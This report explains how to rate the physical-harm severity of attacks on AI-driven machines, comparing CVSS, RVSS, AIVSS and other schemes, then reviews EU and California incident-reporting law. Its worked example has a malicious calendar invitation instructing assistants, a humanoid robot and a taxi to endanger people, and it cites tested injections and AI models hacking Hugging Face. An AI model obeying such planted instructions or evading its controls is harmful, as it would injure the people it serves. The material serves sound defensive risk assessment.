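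Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.84

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.44) = 4.70

Score = 2.84 + 4.70 = 7.54, which CVSS 3.0 rounds up to 7.6

The 0.62 in the first line is the weight for an attacker who has to be nearby. The three numbers in parentheses in the second line stand for a low loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and a high loss of availability. If the assessor also records that the attack affects systems beyond the dongle, the score rises to 8.8. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues consider a difference of 1.2 points far too small for a flaw that could kill people.

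Part of the problem is how they filled in the metrics. An attacker who can send commands to a car has arguably caused a high loss of integrity, and rating it that way would make the scores 8.3 and 9.6. But their main criticism still holds, because the formula doesn't include injury, so a dongle that controlled only the radio could get the same scores.

CVSS 4.0 partly fixes this with its Safety value. Keeping the original judgments about the dongle and recording no effect on other systems gives a score of 7.2, which rises to 9.3 when the Safety value is added.

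RVSS follows the structure of CVSS 3.0 but adds a safety metric to the impact part. The metric covers physical harm to people and surroundings, and the assessor has to consider it separately for each robot. RVSS also distinguishes a robot's internal network from its external one and has several levels of physical access. CVSS gives physical attacks a low weight, which makes sense for a server in a locked room but not for a robot in a shopping mall, where anyone can touch it.

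The two systems also differ in who judges the danger. RVSS includes safety in the base score, so a published score would reflect the danger even if the owner never fills in any metrics. But whoever publishes that score may not know whether the arm works inside a cage or beside a hospital bed. CVSS 4.0 leaves the judgment to the owner, who knows where the robot works but may never assess the danger. An assessor who rates a robot for many buyers could publish two scores, one for a fenced-off robot and one for a robot among people.

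Another RVSS metric, Age, reflects the time since someone first reported the flaw. Age may affect how many attackers know about a flaw, but it doesn't change the physical harm an attack can cause. RVSS scores are also hard to compare with other published ratings, which mostly use CVSS.

### AIVSS and the water plant

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system called AIVSS for AI agents. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The system is still changing, so assessors should record which version they used.

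AIVSS starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to how much freedom the agent has. The assessor gives each of ten factors a score of 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- decisions based on its surroundings
- unpredictable behavior
- reasoning that is hard to trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- changing identities or permissions
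- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The formula is:

AIVSS = [base + (10 − base) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat] × mitigation

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. The default is 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

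In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an AI agent that runs a city's water treatment. The agent shuts off the water supply and starts an automated decontamination. The CVSS base score is 6.9. Six factors get a full point, three get half a point and one gets zero, for a total of 7.5:

6.9 + (3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97) = 9.16, which rounds to 9.2

The ten factors move the attack from medium to critical, but none of them measures how badly anyone could be hurt, how many people the attack could reach or whether they would recover. A critical rating seems reasonable for a city without water, but an agent with the same design that ran an ornamental fountain could get the same factor scores and the same 9.2.

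The base score also leaves out harm to the city. The example's CVSS values record no impact on any subsequent system, although OWASP tells assessors to consider every system the agent can reach. Yet the example gives the agent a full point for working with other agents because it coordinates with "downstream physical infrastructure systems." If an assessor recorded high integrity and availability losses in those systems, the base score would be 8.3 and the AIVSS score 9.5.

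An assessor who used CVSS alone and added the Safety value would also get 9.2, but the match with AIVSS is a coincidence. The risk of a major injury raises the CVSS score to 9.2, whereas the agent's high degree of freedom raises the AIVSS score.

OWASP's other examples make the difference clearer.

| Example | CVSS base | Factor total | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake used to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
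| The water plant | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Missing activity logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| An assistant steered into giving inaccurate answers | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The extortion scores slightly higher than the loss of a city's water supply. The inaccurate assistant gets the largest increase because the formula adds part of the difference between the base score and 10, which is larger when the base score is low. All ten of OWASP's examples end up high or critical, although four start out medium or low. A team would learn little from this ranking about which attack could hurt someone.

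### What safeguards do to an AIVSS score

Strong safeguards would reduce the water plant's AIVSS score from 9.16 to 6.1 (9.16 × 0.67), the largest reduction the formula allows. The plant would get the same reduction for a dosing pump too small to poison anyone as for a well-tested alarm that stops most attacks, although only the pump rules out the poisoning.

The limit produces some odd scores. Even if a safeguard made every kind of harm impossible, the water plant would still score 6.1. The highest possible score with strong safeguards is 10 × 0.67, or 6.7, which is medium, so an attack that could kill hundreds of people could not be rated high if the assessor judged the safeguards strong.

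Human approval has even less effect if the assessor counts it only under the first factor. If a person had to approve every action at the water plant, that factor would fall from 1 to 0 and the score from 9.2 to 8.9, whether or not that person checked the requests.

OWASP acknowledges several of these limits. It calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report how well their safeguards work. It bases the figure on the reasoning that no safeguard can remove all the risk from an unpredictable agent. It also warns that AIVSS scores are ranks rather than amounts, so assessors shouldn't average them or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4. By that rule, the extortion and water plant cases are equally urgent.

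The warning about ranks also raises doubts about the formula. CVSS scores come from experts' rankings too, so the 3.1-point gap between 6.9 and 10 isn't a measured quantity. Multiplying it by 0.75 and 0.97 gives a result that looks more precise than the inputs justify.

AIVSS is more useful for deciding what to change. When most of a score comes from the ten factors, as with the inaccurate assistant, OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than just patching the flaw. Going through the factors for the water plant raises sensible questions, such as whether the agent needs permission to override its own safety settings.

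### Methods for cars and medical devices

ISO/SAE 21434, the car security standard that Nassi and colleagues adapted to rate their attacks on Gemini, rates severity and likelihood separately before combining them into a risk rating. Better defenses lowered the boiler attack's risk rating but not its severity, whereas in AIVSS the same defenses would only lower the final score.

The overall severity is the highest of the four impact grades (financial, operational, safety and privacy), so an attack that is severe for both safety and privacy gets the same result as one that is severe for privacy alone. The assessor should therefore publish all four grades. None of them separately records whether the harm is permanent or how many homes one attack could reach.

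The research organization MITRE wrote a rubric to help assessors apply CVSS 3 consistently to medical devices. It keeps the CVSS formula and adds questions about clinical use, such as whether a flaw could affect the delivery of treatment. Answering the same specific questions makes two hospitals more likely to choose the same value for an abstract metric such as "integrity", which covers an attacker changing the dose on an infusion pump.

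Even with the rubric, the formula doesn't measure injury. A changed dose that causes a headache and one that stops a patient's heart could both be rated as a high loss of integrity, so a hospital needs a separate rating of what would happen to the patient.

### Which system to use

The choice depends on the decision that the score is meant to support.

| System | Good for | What to record beside it |
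|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0, base score | Comparing flaws across products and deciding what to patch first | Whether anyone could be hurt |
| CVSS 4.0 with the Safety value | Flagging a flaw that could seriously injure someone in a particular place | The injury, the number of people and whether they would recover |
| RVSS | Checking for robot-specific problems, such as physical access in public places | A CVSS score for comparison |
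| AIVSS 0.8 | Finding which of an agent's freedoms to restrict | Everything about physical harm |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Design decisions that need separate ratings for severity and likelihood | All four impact grades, permanence and reach |
| MITRE's rubric | Consistent CVSS 3 scores for medical devices | The likely injury to the patient |

For most attacks on physical machines, CVSS 4.0 with the Safety value is the best of these scoring systems for communicating with a security team, because the team probably uses CVSS already. For the warehouse arm, the entry could read: "7.2 (CVSS-B), 9.3 (CVSS-BE with Safety). Worst credible injury: a crushed hand with permanent loss of grip. Up to two workers within reach."

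## A complete assessment and the decisions that follow

Suppose the same malicious calendar invitation reaches four AI systems. It contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to stop obeying its user and endanger people. The first system is a text-only assistant that summarizes a healthy adult's day. The second can also switch an electric boiler on and off. The third is a humanoid robot on a wheeled base, slicing bread for a couple without children. The fourth is a driverless taxi with a passenger assistant that reads the calendar to suggest a destination.

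The injury classes below come from IEC 62061, in which 1 means an injury requiring first aid and 4 means death or the loss of an eye or arm. The rows marked "illustrative" contain invented values.

| | Text-only assistant | Heating assistant | Household humanoid | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Text that the user reads | Software action | Actuator commands | Software action that the driving system carries out |
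| Attacker control (illustrative) | Free choice of words | On or off | Free choice of goal | Destination, and when to stop |
| Tested effect | Gemini read abuse aloud | Gemini turned on a boiler | A planted email led an agent to rewrite a robot arm's settings | In simulation, a displayed pattern brought a car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes |
| Surviving safeguards (illustrative) | The user can check the calendar | A separate thermostat caps the water at 50°C | None | Separate collision avoidance |
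| Worst credible injury (illustrative) | Brief distress, class 1 | A scald that needs a doctor, class 2 | A fatal stab wound, class 4 | A fatal crash, class 4 |
| People one attack could reach (illustrative) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Reversibility (illustrative) | Full, within a day | The scald heals within weeks | None for a death | None for a death |
| Confidence in the severity (illustrative) | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

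Ranked by injury class and then by number of people, the taxi comes first, followed by the humanoid, the heating assistant and the text-only assistant. Likelihood does not affect the order.

### Reasons for each entry

The attacker can make the text-only assistant produce any words, but a healthy adult reading a calendar summary has little reason to do anything dangerous because of them. IEC 62061 has no class for distress, so class 1 is an approximation. Nassi and colleagues rated the abusive message and the boiler attack equally serious for safety, so an assessor could reasonably rank these two systems equally.

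The boiler's rating depends on its thermostat. At 50°C, water takes minutes to burn an adult badly, while at 60°C it takes seconds. The assessor gives the thermostat full credit because the assistant can't change it. If the assistant could raise the thermostat's limit, the assessor would have to consider a permanent scar, which belongs in class 3.

The humanoid's speed limit doesn't count as a safeguard because the robot's model can edit the settings file that contains it. A knife pushed with 20 newtons of force can cut deeply, so the robot doesn't need to be strong. Confidence is only medium because the test behind this entry involved an agent changing a robot arm's settings, and aiming a knife at someone who is moving away is much harder.

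The taxi's collision avoidance protects pedestrians in front of it, but it can't stop another driver from hitting the taxi from behind. The assessment assumes the assistant can make the taxi stop in a highway lane. A car coming around a bend could then hit it at a fatal speed, endangering two passengers in the taxi and three people in the other car.

Two facts could change this entry a great deal. If the taxi always pulled onto the shoulder, a crash would be less likely, but the attacker could still send the passengers somewhere a person was waiting to assault them. If a single model both took passengers' requests and steered, an attack that made the taxi drive into a crowd might be credible. The simulated attack in the table targeted the driving model through its camera, so it is weak evidence about what an attacker could do through an invitation.

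### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change | Effect on the rating | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Taxi, humanoid, heating, text |
| The humanoid can't reach a knife or any other hazard | Humanoid falls to class 3, a broken arm | Unchanged |
| The humanoid has an independent force limit but keeps the knife | Humanoid stays in class 4 | Unchanged |
| Both of these changes | Humanoid falls to class 1, a bruise | Taxi, heating, humanoid, text |
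| 10,000 humanoids run the same model | Humanoids could reach 20,000 people | Humanoid, taxi, heating, text |
| The text-only assistant advises a nurse who always complies | Text rises to class 4, with 20 patients within reach | Text, taxi, humanoid, heating |

Taking the knife out of the robot's hand achieves little by itself, because an attacker who can choose the robot's goal could have it fetch another knife from the drawer or put a pressurized can on the stove. The rating falls only if the robot can't reach such things, for example because it works in a living room behind a door it can't open, and even then it could knock someone over and break their arm.

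A force limit also does little while the robot holds a knife, because a knife needs far less force to injure someone than the limit allows. With the knife and other hazards out of reach, the same limit reduces a broken arm to a bruise. An assessor who tested the two changes separately would conclude that neither affects the severity ranking, but together they move the humanoid below the boiler.

(This assumes that the wheeled base can't tip over.)

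With 10,000 humanoids, the worst injury to any one person stays the same, but many more people could suffer it. The 20,000 figure counts everyone within the robots' reach, and an attack might injure only some of them. If 1% of the robots (100) obeyed the attacker and a fifth of those had someone next to them, the attack would injure 20 people. If the attacker could watch through the cameras and wait for a person to approach each of the 100 robots, the attack would injure 100 people.

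The humanoids move to first place only because the number of taxis stayed at one. If 10,000 taxis also shared a model, they could reach 50,000 people and would return to first place. A fair comparison of two products therefore uses the number of units each company has in service.

A large number of machines can also create a new kind of harm. Ten thousand boilers that draw 3 kilowatts each would add 30 megawatts of demand if they all switched on together. That might overload the local supply if the boilers were all in one town, but would hardly matter if they were spread across a country. An electrical engineer would therefore have to work out whether the attack could cause a blackout. Until then, the entry for that harm should read "not assessed" instead of zero.

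The nurse example changes both who reads the text and whether that reader questions it. Only the change of reader affects the severity, because a nurse can give a patient a fatal dose and the reader of a calendar summary cannot. The nurse's perfect obedience raises the likelihood of harm, because it makes the assistant's output nearly equivalent to a command sent straight to an infusion pump.

To lower the severity, the hospital would need a limit that works even when the nurse complies, such as a pump that can't exceed a safe dose. Relying on the text-only assistant's original place at the bottom of the order would be a mistake, because the same software can move to the top without anyone changing its code.

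### Recording disagreement

Suppose two assessors rate the humanoid. One chooses class 3 because the robot's grip slips before a knife can penetrate deeply. The other chooses class 4 because nobody has tested the grip with a heavier knife. Each should write down a rating and the reasons for it before they talk, so that the more senior or confident assessor doesn't immediately decide the rating for both.

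The record could then read: "Class 3 to 4. The rating is 3 if the grip slips below 20 newtons and 4 if it holds. A test with three knives and an instrumented dummy would settle this." That entry is more useful than "3.5" because the company can see from it what to test next. A rating of 3.5 also doesn't correspond to any injury, since none is halfway between a lost finger and a death.

Averages can also hide how much the assessors disagree. Two assessors who choose 2 and 4 have the same average as two who both choose 3, even though the first two disagree about whether the attack could kill someone and the other two agree that it couldn't.

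More testing can resolve only some disagreements between assessors. They may disagree about a physical fact, such as the strength of the grip, which they can measure. They may have different situations in mind, such as when one assumes that grandchildren visit the home, so they should write separate ratings for homes with and without children. Or they may agree on all the facts but disagree about whether five broken arms are worse than one lost finger. No experiment can answer that, so whoever is responsible for the decision should choose openly.

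The company can leave a disagreement unresolved if it doesn't affect the decision. Suppose the company restricts any machine that could credibly cause a class 4 injury. A range of 1 to 2 leads to the same decision at either end, so further testing can wait. A range of 3 to 4 leads to different decisions, so the company should restrict the humanoid until it has tested the grip.

Assessors can also use a range to avoid making a judgment. A rating of "Class 1 to 4" is useless because it covers every possible outcome. Requiring a specific reason for each end of the range discourages this. If a security team needs a single value to sort thousands of flaws, the assessor can give the team the upper end and keep the range in the full record.

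### Stopping, restricting, repairing or accepting

Likelihood matters again when the company decides how to respond. Stopping the machines is justified when the flaw could credibly kill someone, attackers are using it or could soon, and no narrower measure would work. Restricting functions is better if it removes the dangerous action and leaves the rest of the service intact. A repair removes the flaw itself but takes time and needs testing. Accepting the risk makes sense when the worst harm is small or the remaining chance of it is very low.

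For the original four systems, the decisions might be as follows.

| System | First decision | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Restrict: the assistant can no longer request stops, and passengers confirm any new destination on a separate screen | Repair, then test on a closed track |
| Humanoid | Restrict: no knives or stove, and no reading of invitations from strangers | Add a force limit in separate hardware |
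| Heating assistant | Repair in the next regular update | Check that the thermostat works with the boiler running all day |
| Text-only assistant | Accept until the next update | Review at once if a hospital wants to use it |

A calculation shows why the humanoid's restriction shouldn't wait for its repair. Suppose 10,000 robots are in homes, there is a 10% chance per year that someone launches the attack, and an attack would injure 20 people. If the repair takes 30 days, the expected number of injuries in the meantime is:

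0.10 × 30/365 × 20 = 0.16

If the company can block the use of knives and stoves within a day, the expected number before the restriction takes effect is 0.005, about one-thirtieth as many. Some risk remains afterward, because the robots can still knock people over. Owners would also have to do their own cutting and cooking for a month. If attackers could wait for people to approach, both figures would be five times as high.

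The numbers are invented, and the 10% is especially hard to estimate. But the quick restriction would be the better choice even at 1%, because its downsides are so small. Stopping all the robots would be harder to justify if some of them lifted disabled owners out of bed. The company would first have to arrange for people to do that work.

How the company stops a machine also matters. A stop order sent to every taxi at once could leave hundreds of them in traffic lanes and cause the kind of crash the company is trying to prevent. The company should have each taxi finish its trip or park first, as long as the attacker doesn't control where it goes.

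If the company accepts a risk, it should record who made the decision, why, and what would lead it to reconsider. It should reconsider its decision about the text-only assistant if the assistant gets a new kind of user or any update that lets it operate an appliance. For the boiler, a report that the thermostat sticks could be a reason to reconsider.

### Which laws cover a hijacked robot

Legal definitions, not severity ratings, determine whether a company has to report an incident. Several of these definitions changed in 2026. The table shows the legal position on December 5, 2026.

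| Law | What triggers the duty | Does it cover an injury from a hijacked robot? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm caused by a high-risk AI system | Not directly if the robot is legally machinery | Formally since August 2, 2026, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Possibly, but the duty falls on the model's developer | Already applies |
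| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident | It covers the hijacking, whether or not anyone is hurt | Reporting since September 11, 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | A machine that doesn't meet safety requirements | Yes, as a danger the maker has to design against | From January 20, 2027, with AI rules due by August 2, 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Only in some cases | Since January 1, 2026 |

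If an attacker made a household robot stab someone in the EU today, the robot's maker would therefore have to report the exploited flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act. None of these laws yet imposes an AI-specific duty to report the injury, although general consumer safety law may require the maker to report the accident.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

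- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets serious harm to health broadly enough to include temporary impairment of a body part. A broken forearm would therefore probably count, even though ISO 13849-1 puts it in the lower of two severity classes. Harm can also come through text. In one of the draft's examples, a physician makes a harmful decision after an AI system analyzes a medical image incorrectly.

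The draft treats unexpected behavior as a possible malfunction, which fits a hijacked robot. But it limits causation to intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a maker might argue that an unusual attack was neither.

Because this definition of an infrastructure incident depends on reversibility, it oddly excludes a blackout that engineers fully repair after a week, however many homes lost power. The blackout would qualify if it destroyed specialized equipment that couldn't readily be replaced. Any deaths it caused would count separately, as harm to people.

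Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for an infrastructure incident. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. Under the Commission's draft, software updates and changes to logs can count as such alterations. A company that wants to repair 10,000 robots overnight should therefore notify the authorities first and keep copies of the old model and logs.

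The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It did not change the start date of Article 73, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, Article 73 probably has no high-risk systems to apply to. Designs already on sale by those dates remain exempt unless their makers change them significantly.

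The same regulation moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 73 doesn't apply directly. Cars were already there, so Article 73 doesn't directly cover the driverless taxi either. If the nurse's assistant is legally a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches, and medical device law covers injuries. The heating assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, because the regulation's new definition of a "safety component" isn't meant to include systems that only provide convenience. It could still qualify if its failure endangered someone.

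Article 55 applies instead to developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay," according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If the humanoid ran on such a model, the model's developer might have to report the stabbing even though the robot's maker did not.

#### The Machinery Regulation

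The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a dangerous situation, so it directly covers physical injury from a hijacked machine. A maker that discovers its machine doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform national authorities immediately if it endangers anyone. These duties depend on a defect in the machine and can arise before anybody is hurt.

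The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules that reflect Article 73. These requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the regulation as becoming the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency braking fails to recognize a person, so the brake never engages. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Makers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

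The concern about missing records is justified, since an investigator needs such records to tell an attack from an accident. But the move to the Machinery Regulation is only part of the reason for the wait. The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for other regulated products to the same date, so machinery would probably have had to wait even if it had stayed under the AI Act.

A household humanoid may not count as machinery. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi could be one. Article 73 of the AI Act can still apply directly to radio equipment, provided the robot also meets the Act's other conditions for being high-risk. A maker should settle this classification before the robot goes on sale, because it determines which authority the maker must tell about an injury.

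#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available, and a final report on a severe incident is due within a month.

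The testing company Element explains that a flaw is actively exploited when a malicious actor has found it and is using it. A researcher who demonstrates an attack on their own robot therefore wouldn't trigger the reporting duty, but a criminal who used the same attack on someone else's robot would. An incident is severe if it affects a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code run. Neither definition mentions injury, so a maker would have to report a hijacked robot that hurt no one, but not a robot that broke someone's arm because of an accidental software fault.

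The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before it began. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. The main technical requirements take effect in December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* from Ireland's NCSC. Cars and medical devices have their own rules and fall outside the law, so it would cover the humanoid but not the taxi.

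#### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a robot model built on a frontier model could qualify. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's parameters without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
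- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A backdoor that an attacker put into a frontier model's parameters would meet the first definition if the robot then injured even one person. The malicious invitation wouldn't, because it doesn't change the parameters. The invitation might count as loss of control, but the law doesn't define that term, and a court could decide that it means a model escaping its developer's control, not a stranger giving the model orders.

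The catastrophic-risk definition requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. It includes conduct that would be assault or murder if a human did it, provided there was no meaningful human oversight. In the example of 10,000 humanoids, an attack would fall below the threshold if it seriously injured 20 people and exceed it if it seriously injured 100.

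The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A robot maker that only buys access to a frontier model has no reporting duty under these provisions.

These definitions may soon change. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, the state released next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions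 of a frontier model and its developers. Updating them could bring more robot models under the law, but it wouldn't settle whether an injected instruction counts as loss of control.
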